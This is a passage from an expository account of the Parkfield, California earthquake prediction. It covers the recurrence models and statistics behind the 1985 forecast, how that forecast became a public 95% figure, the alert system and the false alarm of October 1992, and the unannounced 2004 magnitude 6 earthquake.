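The simplest way to turn Reid's elastic rebound theory into a timetable is the time-predictable model. Plate movement loads the fault at a constant rate, and the fault always breaks at the same level of stress, but the amount of stress it releases can vary. After a large slip the fault needs longer to recover. If an earthquake slips by a distance $D$ and plate movement makes up that distance at a rate $v$, the wait until the next earthquake is

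$$T = \frac{D}{v}$$

The time-predictable model, in which the wait after an earthquake is proportional to its slip, failed at Parkfield. At the loading rate of 2.8 centimetres a year that Bakun and Lindh used, the 12-year wait after the 1922 earthquake would imply a slip of about 34 centimetres, and the 32-year wait after the 1934 earthquake would imply about 90. But the seismograms indicated that the two earthquakes were about the same size.

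Bakun and Lindh replaced the earlier model with the Parkfield recurrence model. The loading rate and the upper limit on stress stay the same, but every earthquake releases the same amount of stress, equivalent to 60 centimetres of slip. An earthquake can occasionally come early, before stress reaches the limit, but it can't come late.

The model is attractive because it explains both the short wait before the 1934 earthquake and the long one after it. By June 1934 the fault had recovered only 34 of the 60 centimetres it had slipped in 1922. It then slipped another 60, which left it 86 centimetres short of the limit. At 2.8 centimetres a year, recovery would take almost 31 years, until early 1965, and the next earthquake came in June 1966. The early earthquake in 1934 lengthened the next interval, so the two intervals together still came to 44 years, twice the average. From 1966 the fault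 needed to recover another 60 centimetres, which would take a little over 21 years, until around the end of 1987.

But that date depends on the loading rate. Elsewhere in the paper, Bakun and Lindh give the rate as 3.5 centimetres a year. At that rate, the fault would recover 60 centimetres in 17 years and reach its limit in 1983.

Bakun and McEvilly (1984), in *Recurrence models and Parkfield, California, earthquakes*, treated the sequence as strictly periodic and described the 1934 earthquake's arrival ten years early as unexplained. They expected the next earthquake between 1983 and 1993. A year later, Bakun and Lindh proposed that the 1934 mainshock had been triggered by a magnitude 5.0 earthquake, which broke the fault about 3 kilometres to the northwest 55 hours earlier. Its rupture ran southeast, towards where the mainshock would start, which would have efficiently added stress there.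 They also noticed that earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above became rare after both 1934 and 1966 and resumed in 1953 and 1975, roughly midway through each cycle. Perhaps moderate earthquakes resumed at a second, lower level of stress, at which one of them could set off the mainshock. The fault would have reached that level at about the time of the 1934 earthquake.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but it explained only one case, and two others counted against it. Similar earthquakes of about magnitude 5 occurred near the same spot in 1956 and 1975 and triggered nothing. Bakun and Lindh acknowledged in a note that they could not say why the trigger had worked only in 1934, and that such out-of-sequence events might be statistical fluctuations. If so, there was no good reason to treat 1934 differently from the other dates.

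### Six dates and a straight line

To get from the model to a forecast, Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and drew the best-fitting straight line through their dates. They left out the date of the 1934 earthquake but kept its place in the count, so 1966 remained number 6. Their line is

$$T = 1836.2 + 21.7\,I$$

where $I$ is the earthquake's number and $T$ its date. For the seventh earthquake this gives 1988.0 (before rounding, the slope is nearer 21.69). The table compares their line with a line through all six dates. Positive misfits mean that an earthquake came later than the line implies.

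| Number | Earthquake | Misfit without 1934 (years) | Misfit with all six (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 2 | February 1881 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| 3 | March 1901 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| 4 | March 1922 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| 5 | June 1934 | left out (−10.2) | −7.2 |
| 6 | June 1966 | +0.2 | +4.1 |
| 7 | Next earthquake | expected 1988.0 | expected 1983.2 |

Without 1934 the fit is superb. The margin of error for the next date then follows from the standard formula for extending a line by one point:

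$$\pm\, t\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(7-\bar{I})^2}{\sum (I-\bar{I})^2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dates, $\bar{I}$ is the average of their numbers, and $s$ is the typical misfit. The factor $t$ widens the margin when there are few points. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of dates minus two, because the line's slope and starting point are both estimated from the dates. With five dates there are three degrees of freedom, so $t$ is 3.18 for 95% confidence. The misfit $s$ is 1.1 years and the square root is 1.47. Multiplying the three gives 5.2 years, the margin in the published forecast of 1988.0 ± 5.2.

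The forecast's precision came almost entirely from leaving out one of the six dates. With all six, $t$ falls slightly, to 2.78, and the square root falls to 1.37, but $s$ rises to 4.4 years, so the margin is about 17 years. The forecast becomes 1983 ± 17, a window that opens in 1966, within weeks of the last earthquake, and closes at the end of 1999.

Bakun and Lindh said that they had left out the 1934 earthquake, and their model gave them a reason. If that earthquake happened at a lower stress than the others, its date can't be used to estimate when the fault reaches its upper stress limit. But the same dates had suggested the model. Removing the worst-fitting of six points makes the other five fit better, and the formula does not account for that choice.

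They also overstated how regular the sequence was. They called the times between earthquakes "remarkably uniform", with an average of 21.9 ± 3.1 years. The 3.1 is the uncertainty of the average, but the intervals themselves (24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years) have a standard deviation of 7.2 years.

Some of the best criticism of the calculation is in the paper's own footnote 29. It warns that the 95% interval has extremely limited significance, because there are only three degrees of freedom and the misfits do not seem to follow the bell curve that the formula assumes. It then gives the result of another method, based on long-term probabilities, which put the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 at 67%. If earthquakes struck at random, once every 21.9 years on average, the chance over the same 8.2 years would be

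$$1 - e^{-8.2/21.9} \approx 31\%$$

By that comparison, the regularity of the Parkfield sequence roughly doubled the estimated chance of an earthquake. A 67% forecast would still have been a good reason to put instruments there.

### How 95% became the public figure

The official endorsements came before the paper. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the director of the USGS, took up Parkfield in November 1984, at its first meeting under a new chairman, Lynn Sykes. Sykes was one of the three scientists behind the dilatancy theory. In an interview with Genuth (1994, *Lynn Sykes*), he recalled wanting the council to review long-term forecasts for dangerous areas instead of spending its time on quack predictions. The USGS asked the council to begin with Parkfield.

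The council saw a draft of Bakun and Lindh's paper, and Shearer (1985) reprinted that draft in full in *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*. Unlike the published version, the draft showed both lines. The line through all six dates put the next earthquake in the spring of 1983, which had already passed, and leaving out 1934 moved it to the beginning of 1988. The draft's window was also much narrower, at 1988.0 ± 1.8 years. That was twice the typical misfit of the five dates, with no allowance for the small number of dates or for the extra uncertainty of extending the line. Lindh gave ± 4 years at the meeting, and the journal article gave ± 5.2 nine months later. The window nearly tripled in width within a year, with no new earthquakes to consider, which suggests that nobody had a reliable estimate of the uncertainty.

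The minutes, which are only a summary, record no question about the treatment of 1934. Members discussed the opportunity for research and public education, instruments, and how to tell the public. Robert Wallace of the USGS suggested deciding that same day, as a dry run for a formal warning. The council endorsed "the general aspects of the prediction", with a date of 1988 ± 4 years, and declared that Parkfield offered the best chance in the country of a successful prediction. It added that the rupture had a significant chance of continuing southeast and growing to magnitude 7 or more.

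The council was not very independent. Of the eleven members present, six worked for the USGS, as did Bakun and Lindh. A seventh, McEvilly, had co-written the two earlier papers. He had warned earlier in the meeting that the council could face a conflict of interest if it reviewed predictions it had helped to guide. Keiiti Aki, of the University of Southern California, suggested that the council act as a jury while others argued for and against each prediction. That might have helped here, because someone would have had to argue that 1934 belonged in the calculation.

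California's own council then reviewed the work and endorsed it too. On 4 April 1985 the director of the USGS wrote to the state's Office of Emergency Services that calculations indicated "a 95 percent probability that this earthquake will occur in the 1985-1993 interval". The director did not issue a hazard warning, however, and stressed that the earthquake might come without any clear signal beforehand. Shearer (1985) also reprinted the letter in the next *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*.

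The letter mistakenly presented a 95% confidence interval as an unconditional 95% chance of an earthquake. The 95% described how often such an interval would contain the date of the next earthquake if the model were correct, the misfits followed a bell curve, and 1934 really was an exception. The overall probability is 95% multiplied by the chance that the model is right, plus the chance of an earthquake under the alternatives multiplied by the chance that the model is wrong. If someone in 1985 thought the model 50% likely to be right, and otherwise gave the earthquake a 60% chance, the overall probability would be about 78%.

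The next day's USGS press release, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), gave the probability as "over 90 percent". The footnote with the 67% figure appeared four months later, at the end of a scientific article, and had little effect on public descriptions of the forecast. By January 1986, USGS and the National Science Foundation were using the forecast to seek funding. Their *Proposed Initiative for Capitalizing on the Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction* (1986) called the earthquake a "high-probability event" and proposed more research at Parkfield.

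*Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993) describes this as the first earthquake prediction that either council had approved, and also attaches 95% confidence to it. The councils called it a "long-term prediction", meaning one with a window of a few years to a few decades. It specified a place, a magnitude and a deadline, so anyone could check whether it came true. Most precursor claims of the previous twenty years were far harder to check.

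### Savage's criticism and the other estimates

Savage, the most persistent critic, also worked at the USGS. *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Savage, 1991) called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc. It estimated that a less contrived forecast would have given a 60% chance, plus or minus 20 percentage points, of the predicted earthquake occurring between 1985 and 1993.

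Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, argued that the forecast's deadline was too late. The interval of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years allows a 2.5% chance that the earthquake comes before it and a 2.5% chance that it comes after. But by 1985 the earthquake had already failed to come early, so the whole 5% should have gone on the late side. That would have made the deadline earlier, in October 1991.

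The fallacy in the title is broader. Bakun and Lindh had not considered other explanations of the same dates, and Savage argued that those explanations would account for the earthquake better even if it came soon. The probabilities support this fairly well. An earthquake before 1993 had a 95% chance under their model and about 60% under Savage's alternative, so its arrival would have raised the odds in favour of their model by a factor of only 1.6. The absence of an earthquake had a 5% chance under their model and 40% under the alternative, and would have cut the odds by a factor of eight. This imbalance isn't a reason against running the experiment, but a success would have persuaded many people, on rather weak evidence, that the fault produced earthquakes at regular intervals.

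Parkfield had produced few earthquakes, so other researchers drew on data from other faults. In 1987 Stuart Nishenko and Ray Buland collected the intervals between characteristic earthquakes in many parts of the world and divided each by the average for its own fault. As Roeloffs and Langbein explain, the pooled values fitted a lognormal curve, which excludes negative intervals and has a longer tail on the late side. About two-thirds of intervals on this curve fall between 81% and 123% of the average. Parkfield's earthquakes were less regular than that, although the fault was thought to be a model of regularity. When Savage drew artificial sequences from the curve, only 2% of them fitted it as badly as the real Parkfield dates did.

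The 22-year pattern also depended on which earthquakes were counted. No seismograph recorded earthquakes in central California before 1898. Tousson Toppozada of the California Division of Mines and Geology searched historical documents and found two more earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, that seem to have occurred on the San Andreas fault near Parkfield. With these included, the intervals become roughly 20, 4, 20, 7, 14, 12 and 32 years, and the regular 22-year pattern disappears. Both earthquakes may have been smaller than the others, which would justify leaving them out of a series of characteristic earthquakes, but nobody knows the size of the 1877 earthquake well enough to be sure.

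The next table compares the methods by the chance each gives of an earthquake between 1985 and early 1993, given that none had occurred by the start of 1985. The figures marked "about" come from applying the published curves and dates to that period.

| Method | Chance of an earthquake |
|---|---|
| Straight line without 1934, as the USGS announced it | 95% |
| Lognormal curve pooled from many faults | about 82% |
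| Straight line through all six dates | about 77% |
| Alternative method in Bakun and Lindh's footnote | 67% |
| Savage's less contrived forecast | 60 ± 20% |
| Lognormal curve fitted to Parkfield alone | about 60% |
| The same, with 1877 and 1908 added | about 50% |
| Earthquakes at random, every 21.9 years on average | 31% |

Every method except the one that assumes random timing gives the earthquake at least a 50% chance. The forecast was therefore reasonable, and Parkfield was probably the best place in California to make it. But the announced probability of 95% was well above the other estimates. Eight years without the earthquake would be a serious failure for a 95% forecast, but only mildly surprising if the probability were 60%.

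Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, question the choice of Parkfield. They argue that the characteristic earthquake model rests largely on selected data that may be biased. Seismologists noticed Parkfield because its record looked regular, and some records will look regular by luck. If six earthquakes strike at random times, there is about a 1.6% chance that the five intervals between them will be at least as even as Parkfield's. Few faults have a record this long, so luck is not an obvious explanation, but it becomes more plausible if researchers also have some freedom over which earthquakes to include.

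One argument for the forecast relied on survey measurements rather than the dates of past earthquakes. Surveyors had measured distances across the fault repeatedly since 1966, and several groups used the results to estimate how much slip the fault had stored. Most concluded that by about 1986 it had stored as much as it released in 1966, and one analysis suggested that this had taken only about 12 years. Roeloffs and Langbein point out that this much stored slip is necessary for another such earthquake but not sufficient. The fault could instead break later in a larger one.

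Later evidence suggests that earthquakes at Parkfield may not reset the fault, as a regular schedule would require. Tormann, Wiemer and Hardebeck (2012), in *Earthquake recurrence models fail when earthquakes fail to reset the stress field*, found that the b-value of small earthquakes at Parkfield stayed stable, and inferred that magnitude 6 earthquakes leave part of the stress in place. Bakun and Lindh had assumed something similar, since their model required enough stress in 1934 for a full-sized earthquake ten years early. But if the fault always holds enough stress for another earthquake, it could break early in any cycle, and 1934 would not be much of an exception.

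## 1985 to 2004: Parkfield's false alarm, missed deadline and unannounced earthquake

With the Parkfield experiment, the USGS wanted to record a moderate earthquake from close range and hoped to warn the public up to three days before one struck. The agency and the state of California each paid $1 million to start it. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had both begun beneath Middle Mountain, at the northwest end of the 1966 rupture, so scientists designed the search for warning signs around that spot.

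### What the instruments could detect

By late 1992 researchers were running 21 networks of instruments to look for signs of a coming earthquake, and ten more to record the shaking and its effects, including video cameras trained on the fault. No other prediction site had such dense or varied instruments, according to Roeloffs and Langbein. Six of the networks could set off an alert.

| Network | Size | Smallest detectable change |
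|---|---|---|
| Seismometers | 40 sites | An earthquake of magnitude 1 |
| Strainmeters in boreholes | 6 sites | One part in a billion |
| Creepmeters, which measure slip across the fault | 13 sites | 0.01 millimetres |
| Water wells | 10 sites | 1 millimetre in water level |
| Magnetometers | 7 sites | 0.25 nanotesla, about 1/200,000 of the Earth's field |
| Laser distance measurements | 18 lines | 1 millimetre |

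For the strainmeters and wells, these figures apply only to changes that happen within a day. The ground is always drifting slightly, so a slower change has to be larger to be detected. In October 1992, during a magnitude 4.7 earthquake, about a square kilometre of fault slipped by 20 centimetres at a depth of 10 kilometres, and the strainmeters in the northern half of the area registered at most 20 parts in a billion. Roeloffs and Langbein calculated that the strainmeters would not have revealed the same slip if it had taken two or three days. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake has about 1% of the moment (the measure of size behind the magnitude scale) of a magnitude 6. The fault could therefore release about that fraction of the coming earthquake's moment over a few days without anyone knowing.

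Some computer models of the fault suggested there would be more to see than that. In one from 1985, slip at depth sped up enough to accelerate creep at the surface in the last one to three years before an earthquake. In another, from 1992, the early slip never reached the surface but strained the rock there by 5 to 40 parts in a billion over the last several days. At least the upper part of that range should have been detectable. A third model was less encouraging because it produced earthquakes at irregular intervals, with a different pattern of foreshocks each time.

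The instruments soon recorded signals of the kind that researchers elsewhere had called precursors. The water level in a well on Middle Mountain, 400 metres from the fault, changed abruptly several times a year, by as much as 20 centimetres, whenever the fault nearby crept. No magnitude 6 earthquake followed any of these changes. In April 1989 the electrical resistance of the ground seemed to change by at least 10% as two strainmeters recorded an anomaly, and a magnitude 3.7 earthquake occurred about a month later. But the resistance change was about a hundred times too large for the measured strain to explain.

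Small earthquakes also seemed to become less frequent from 1986. Max Wyss and colleagues inferred that the mainshock would come around 1990, and no later than March 1992. In 1992 USGS staff showed that the apparent lull came from changes in how the seismic network calculated magnitudes. Researchers had monitored Parkfield long enough to find out how often the same signal appears without an earthquake following, which they had not done at most places where people have reported precursors.

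### The alert levels

The USGS wrote a formal plan for issuing warnings partly because California had made its funding conditional on a serious attempt to predict the earthquake. Shearer recorded in the minutes of the national council's March 1986 meeting that the plan lacked much of the rigour of a scientific article. The council adopted it provisionally, with an update due in about six months. A version from 1987 was still in force in 1992.

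The plan had five levels, the lowest of which simply meant that nothing unusual was happening.

| Level | Earthquake under Middle Mountain | Chance of a magnitude 6 within 72 hours | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Magnitude 4.5 | 37% or more | State warns the public |
| B | Magnitude 3.5 | 11–37% | USGS tells the state |
| C | Magnitude 2.5 | 2.8–11% | USGS tells the state |
| D | Magnitude 1.5 | 0.7–2.8% | Scientists watch more closely |

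Fault creep could also raise the alert level. In a later USGS version of the rules, level A required more than half a millimetre of creep an hour for six to ten hours on several creepmeters, or more than 5 millimetres in a shorter time. Scientists had to discount creep after rain. They had met this problem in March 1991, when 5 millimetres of creep in 16 hours of wet weather triggered a level B alert.

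Scientists based the thresholds for earthquakes and creep on what people had noticed before the 1966 earthquake. They had no such data for the other instruments, so they set those thresholds by rarity. A strain signal, for example, could trigger a given alert level if it was about as rare as an earthquake that triggered the same level. This is a sensible way to decide when to page a seismologist, but it can't support a probability that a large earthquake will follow. A signal might be as rare as a magnitude 3.5 earthquake and have nothing to do with the next magnitude 6.

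### Where the 37% came from

The figure for level A is the chance that a magnitude 4.5 earthquake under Middle Mountain is a foreshock and that the mainshock will follow within 72 hours. The published plan barely explained it. Lindh and Lim (1995), in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios*, reconstructed the calculation, and Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, did much the same. It has five steps:

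1. Between 1971 and 1984, ordinary earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more occurred under Middle Mountain at a rate of $10^{1.86-0.62M}$ a year. For magnitude 4.5 that is about 0.12 a year, or one every eight or nine years.
2. Two of the last four mainshocks, those of 1934 and 1966, had foreshocks of about magnitude 5. If half of all mainshocks have one, and a mainshock comes every 21.7 years, there are 0.5/21.7, or 0.023, such foreshocks a year.
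3. Dividing 0.023 by 0.12 gives a chance of about 19% that the earthquake is a foreshock.
4. The mainshock may not come at once. The planners assumed that it becomes less likely as the hours pass, and put 79% of the remaining chance in the first 72 hours. This leaves 15%.
5. The earthquake was supposedly due. The 1985 forecast implied a 15% chance of it in the coming year, compared with 4.6% if earthquakes struck at random every 21.7 years on average. That is 3.3 times as high, so the planners multiplied the odds by 3.3. A 15% chance is odds of about 0.18 to 1. Multiplying gives 0.59 to 1, which is a chance of 37%.

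The same steps produce the other thresholds in the table. Without the fifth step, a level A alert would have meant a 15% chance, so the long-term forecast that the earthquake was due more than doubled the probability.

Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, worked out the general method properly. When an earthquake occurs near a fault, it is either a foreshock ($F$) of the expected mainshock ($C$) or an ordinary background earthquake ($B$), and nobody can yet tell which. The chance that the mainshock will follow is then

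$$P(C \mid F \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(B)}$$

Here $P(C)$ is the chance of the mainshock in any three-day window, taken from the long-term forecast. $P(F \mid C)$ is the share of mainshocks that have a foreshock of the observed size, and $P(B)$ is the chance of a background earthquake of that size in three days. The numerator is the chance of a foreshock, and the denominator is the chance of any earthquake of that size. Lindh and Lim compare this to drawing a ball from an urn in which white balls are foreshocks and black balls are background earthquakes. The chance of drawing white is the number of white balls divided by the total number of balls.

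The planners had divided the white balls by the black ones. This mistake makes little difference for small earthquakes, but above about magnitude 5.6 the ratio exceeds 100%. Correcting it alone would have lowered the level A figure from 37% to about 33%. A second small mistake had the opposite effect, and the two happened to cancel at magnitude 4.5. Lindh, who had helped write the plan, admitted he had been "winging it" and attributed the result to luck.

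### October 1992

At 10:28 p.m. on Monday 19 October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck under Middle Mountain. Eighteen minutes later, the USGS told the state's Office of Emergency Services that Parkfield was at level B, and six minutes after that it raised the alert to level A, according to NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), a review by a working group of the national council. The state alerted seven counties within minutes and issued a press release at 1 a.m. This was the first short-term earthquake warning in the United States under a plan that the national and state councils had approved.

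Two sociologists flew in from Colorado on the second day of the alert to study how people were responding. *Social Response to the First "A" Alert* (Fitzpatrick and O'Brien, 1992) reports that the region mostly treated the warning as a useful drill. Fire crews parked their engines outside in case the stations collapsed. Schools practised taking cover, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant stopped moving fuel. In Coalinga, which an earthquake had badly damaged in 1983, the fire chief sounded the civil defence siren. The main electricity company made no special preparations, on the grounds that it could not know in advance what would break. So many reporters came to Parkfield, a town of about 34 people, that the state had to move its command post there from a site with better communications.

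Senior officials told the sociologists that the alert was credible and worthwhile. Lower-ranking firefighters and police officers were more likely to call it a nuisance, though some of the police had gone home and secured their glassware. The interviews were informal and the sociologists documented a little over 27 of them, so they are weak evidence of opinion in the 122,000 households that had received a brochure about the prediction. Some emergency managers worried that the public would start to ignore level A alerts if there were too many.

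By Thursday morning the announced chance had dropped to about 5%. The alert expired that night without a larger earthquake. On Sunday evening a magnitude 3.9 earthquake set off a level B alert, and again no larger one followed.

In hindsight, the magnitude 4.7 earthquake was not an especially convincing foreshock. It struck 5 kilometres southeast of the 1934 and 1966 foreshocks, and its seismograms most resembled those of a January 1975 earthquake that was not followed by a larger one. But it ruptured northwestwards, as earlier foreshocks had, and added about as much stress at the point where the 1966 earthquake began as two months of plate movement. The magnitude 4.7 earthquake also had an apparent precursor of its own. The fault directly above it had crept in a series of episodes during the first days of October, and two small earthquakes had followed at almost the same place. However,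 creepmeters had recorded eight similar series since 1988, and only one was followed by earthquakes beneath the creeping section.

The planners had expected a level A alert about every 55 months, and two out of three to be false. A second came in November 1993, after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake, and it was also false. Two alerts in eight and a half years is close to the planned rate. Two false alerts are also weak evidence against the 37% figure, because if each alert had a 37% chance of being right, both would still be false 40% of the time. The inputs used to calculate the figure gave better reasons to doubt it.

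### Why the probability fell as the wait lengthened

The official prediction window closed on 31 December 1992 without a magnitude 6 earthquake. The working group concluded that the 1985 model was too simple for Parkfield, and that the forecast should have included the chance that the model was wrong. It still wanted the experiment to continue, because Parkfield seemed the most likely place in the country to record a moderate earthquake, and running the instruments cost little compared with installing them.

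How likely was the earthquake now? Roeloffs and Langbein give three estimates of the chance that it would come before 1995, given that it had not come by October 1993, 27.3 years after the last one. Each uses a lognormal curve for the intervals between earthquakes, and the calculation is the same for all three. If $S(t)$ is the share of intervals longer than $t$ years, the chance that a wait of $t$ years will end within the next $d$ years is

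$$1 - \frac{S(t+d)}{S(t)}$$

The results depend on how regular the modeller thinks the earthquakes are:

| Curve | Typical interval | Chance before 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to many faults around the world | 21 years | 30% |
| Fitted to Parkfield's six dates | 21 years | 15% |
| Parkfield, with possible earthquakes in 1877 and 1908 added | 13 years | 9% |

On the first curve, the earthquakes are fairly regular and only about a tenth of intervals last longer than 27 years, so a fault that has gone that long without an earthquake should break soon. The third curve is so broad that a long wait is little sign that an earthquake is near. It gives the lowest chance of an earthquake in the next year or so, even though it has the shortest typical interval.

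Paul Davis, David Jackson and Yan Kagan pointed out in 1989 that if the current wait is included in the data, the estimated chance of an earthquake in the following year falls the longer Parkfield stays quiet. An unusually long wait is evidence that the intervals between earthquakes vary more than previously thought, and a fault with more variable intervals is less likely to break in any particular year.

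As a simplified example, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses: the fault is regular and now has a 30% chance of breaking each year, or it is irregular and has a 5% chance. The overall chance for the next year is the average, 17.5%. Five quiet years would have only a 17% chance if the fault is regular, compared with 77% if it is irregular. After five such years, the probability that the fault is regular drops from 50% to 18%, and the overall chance of a break in the next year drops to about 9%.

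The result is compatible with stress on the fault rising as the plates move, because nobody knows how much stress the fault can hold. Each quiet year is evidence that it can hold more, or that it broke early on previous occasions. The working group noted that different models' estimates of the chance of an earthquake clustered around 10% a year. At that rate, there was a 29% chance that Parkfield would stay quiet for as long as it then did.

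The lower long-term probability also undermined the alerts. Michael and Jones used 10% a year instead of 15% in the Agnew–Jones formula, and they counted more background earthquakes because activity had picked up since October 1992. Their largest change was to the foreshock rate, which the planners had assumed was 50% for Parkfield. Of 33 moderate earthquakes on similar faults in California, 17 had foreshocks within three units of magnitude, which implied that about 15% would have one within a single unit. If the true rate is 15%, at least two of four mainshocks would have such foreshocks by chance about 11% of the time, so Michael and Jones saw no good reason to treat Parkfield as special.

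With these inputs, the chance that a magnitude 4.5 earthquake would be followed by a mainshock fell from 37% to 4%, 7% or 13%, depending on the size of the area considered around Middle Mountain. The 7% figure is for the area used in the original plan, and it implies that ordinary earthquakes of that size are about 13 times as common as foreshocks.

Lindh and Lim objected that the statistical test of the foreshocks depends on an arbitrary choice of range. The 1934 and 1966 foreshocks were both almost exactly magnitude 5, and Parkfield does look unusual if one asks how often that would happen by chance. But their own estimate had also fallen, to an 18% chance of a mainshock after a magnitude 5 earthquake near the 1966 starting point. The original plan had given at least 37% after a magnitude 4.5.

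Michael and Jones (1998), in *Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California, Revisited*, kept the lower probabilities and added a plausible range for them. The range was so wide that they questioned whether the probabilities were useful. They attributed the width partly to how much was known about Parkfield. On a less familiar fault, a seismologist would use the Californian average. At Parkfield there were arguments for using the local foreshock record or ignoring it, and for a small alert area or a large one, and each choice changed the probability.

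The USGS revised its rules so that an earthquake could trigger level A only if special studies showed it to be a repeat of the magnitude 5 foreshock of 1934 and 1966. The October 1992 earthquake was outside the stricter zone around that foreshock's location, so under the new rules it would apparently have reached level C, which starts at 2.8%, and there would have been no public warning.

### 28 September 2004

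The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 38 years after the previous one, and injured nobody. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) call it the best recorded earthquake in the world up to that time. The next table compares it with what seismologists had expected.

| | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
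| Stretch of fault | The Parkfield section | The Parkfield section |
| Date | 1988, or by early 1993 at the latest | September 2004 |
| Starting point | Under Middle Mountain, at the northwest end | Near Gold Hill, about 20 kilometres to the southeast |
| Direction of rupture | Southeast | Northwest |
| Foreshock | Perhaps a magnitude 5, minutes to days before | None of that size |

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the error in the predicted date. Even a straight line fitted to all six earlier earthquake dates, with its margin of 17 years, would have put the deadline at the end of 1999, and the earthquake came in 2004.

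Two common models of earthquake timing also failed. The time-predictable model, which the earlier dates had already contradicted, predicted an earthquake by about 1986 on most estimates. The slip-predictable model allows an earthquake at any time but requires it to release all the strain stored since the last one, so after 38 years the earthquake should have been larger than magnitude 6. Continued creep on the fault afterwards roughly doubled the total moment, but the total was still too small. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake at Coalinga in 1983 may have relieved some stress and delayed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years, but that leaves most of the delay unexplained.

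Michael and Jones had warned in 1995 that the next rupture might not start under Middle Mountain. Most of the slip in 1934 and 1966 had occurred 8 to 25 kilometres southeast of there, and they thought a rupture could begin anywhere along the edge of that area. The alert rules never fully accounted for this possibility. A magnitude 5 foreshock near Gold Hill in 2004 would have triggered only a level C alert.

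There was no such foreshock, and researchers who checked the records of strain, water level, electric and magnetic fields and small earthquakes found nothing statistically significant before the mainshock. The borehole strainmeters set the tightest limits on any precursor. Malcolm Johnston of the USGS and colleagues found that strain was steady to about one part in 100 billion ($10^{-11}$) in the final seconds. They inferred that the patch where slip began was probably less than 30 metres across, and that any slip there before the rupture spread had a smaller moment than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, which has about 1/500,000 of the mainshock's moment.

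This result fits the argument of Geller and colleagues that a large earthquake is a small one that did not stop. If a magnitude 6 earthquake can start from a patch 30 metres across, even a seismologist watching that patch would struggle to tell whether a magnitude 2 or a magnitude 6 was coming. The result also counts against the models in which slip built up over a much larger area and strained the surface noticeably for days.

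But the limit is much looser for slower changes. By Roeloffs and Langbein's estimate for the 1992 earthquake, slip with around 1% of the mainshock's moment could have gone unnoticed if it was spread over two or three days. Deep slip would have been even harder to detect. In 2009 David Shelly, also of the USGS, reported signs of such slip in tremor, a faint, prolonged shaking from the deep roots of some faults. During the three months before the 2004 earthquake, tremor was more frequent than usual and kept migrating along the fault in one direction. Shelly inferred that the fault had been creeping faster than normal about 16 kilometres below the point where the earthquake later started.

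This is physically plausible, and tremor can reveal slip that instruments at the surface would not register. But Shelly found the pattern years after the earthquake, in a record that ran from 2001 to 2008 and contained only one magnitude 6, so the migration is a single suggestive case so far. Shelly also saw no obvious short-term precursor.

In 1973, Scholz and colleagues raised the possibility that all earthquakes have precursors people could use. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake refutes that idea, unless its precursors were too small or too deep for some of the best instruments available to detect. A single earthquake cannot, however, show that precursors never occur.

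### Did the prediction fail, and did the experiment?

Jackson and Kagan judged the prediction unsuccessful and did not accept the 2004 earthquake as a late fulfilment of it. They argued that the earthquake differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described, and that a similar earthquake would have been expected anyway under a simple null hypothesis. They also argued that Bakun and Lindh's statement was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction.

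The last charge has some merit, though it may seem harsh because the prediction named a place, a size and a deadline. In 1995, two years after the deadline, Michael and Jones were still trying to settle what would count as the Parkfield earthquake. The alert plan described an earthquake of magnitude "about 6" near Parkfield. Michael and Jones proposed a magnitude of at least 5.7, with a break at the surface within 5 kilometres of the mapped fault and between two stated latitudes. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake just outside that area in 1991 would probably have led to a long argument about whether it counted.

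Jackson and Kagan are also right that the 2004 earthquake is poor evidence for a regular cycle. Even if earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, every 21.9 years on average, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004.

Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) drew a different lesson in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*. The nineteen scientists, most of them veterans of the experiment, concluded from the lack of obvious precursors that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. They recommended working to better predict where the ground will shake hard, and how hard. They considered the data the main result, because a large earthquake had never before struck in the middle of a dense network built to record it.

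The two papers agree that the prediction failed and that the earthquake came without warning, but they disagree about whether the idea behind the forecast is worth keeping. Harris and Arrowsmith report that Bakun and colleagues thought the timing of Parkfield earthquakes might not be random, while Jackson and Kagan suspected that the pattern came from people's choices about which magnitudes to include. The 2004 date doesn't settle the disagreement, because the calculation of how regular the sequence is can't test whether the list of earthquakes is sound. If it is, the sequence still looks more regular than chance. With the new 38-year interval added, random timing would produce a sequence at least this even about 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% before. Jackson and Kagan's stronger complaint is that the original characteristic earthquake model had failed comprehensive tests on other faults,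 and that official hazard calculations still used versions of it with extra adjustable parameters that made them harder to refute.

One forecast for Parkfield did come true. In 1988 a working group on Californian earthquakes put the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake there before 2018 at more than 90%. This was much less impressive than a prediction to within five years, but it justified leaving the instruments in place.

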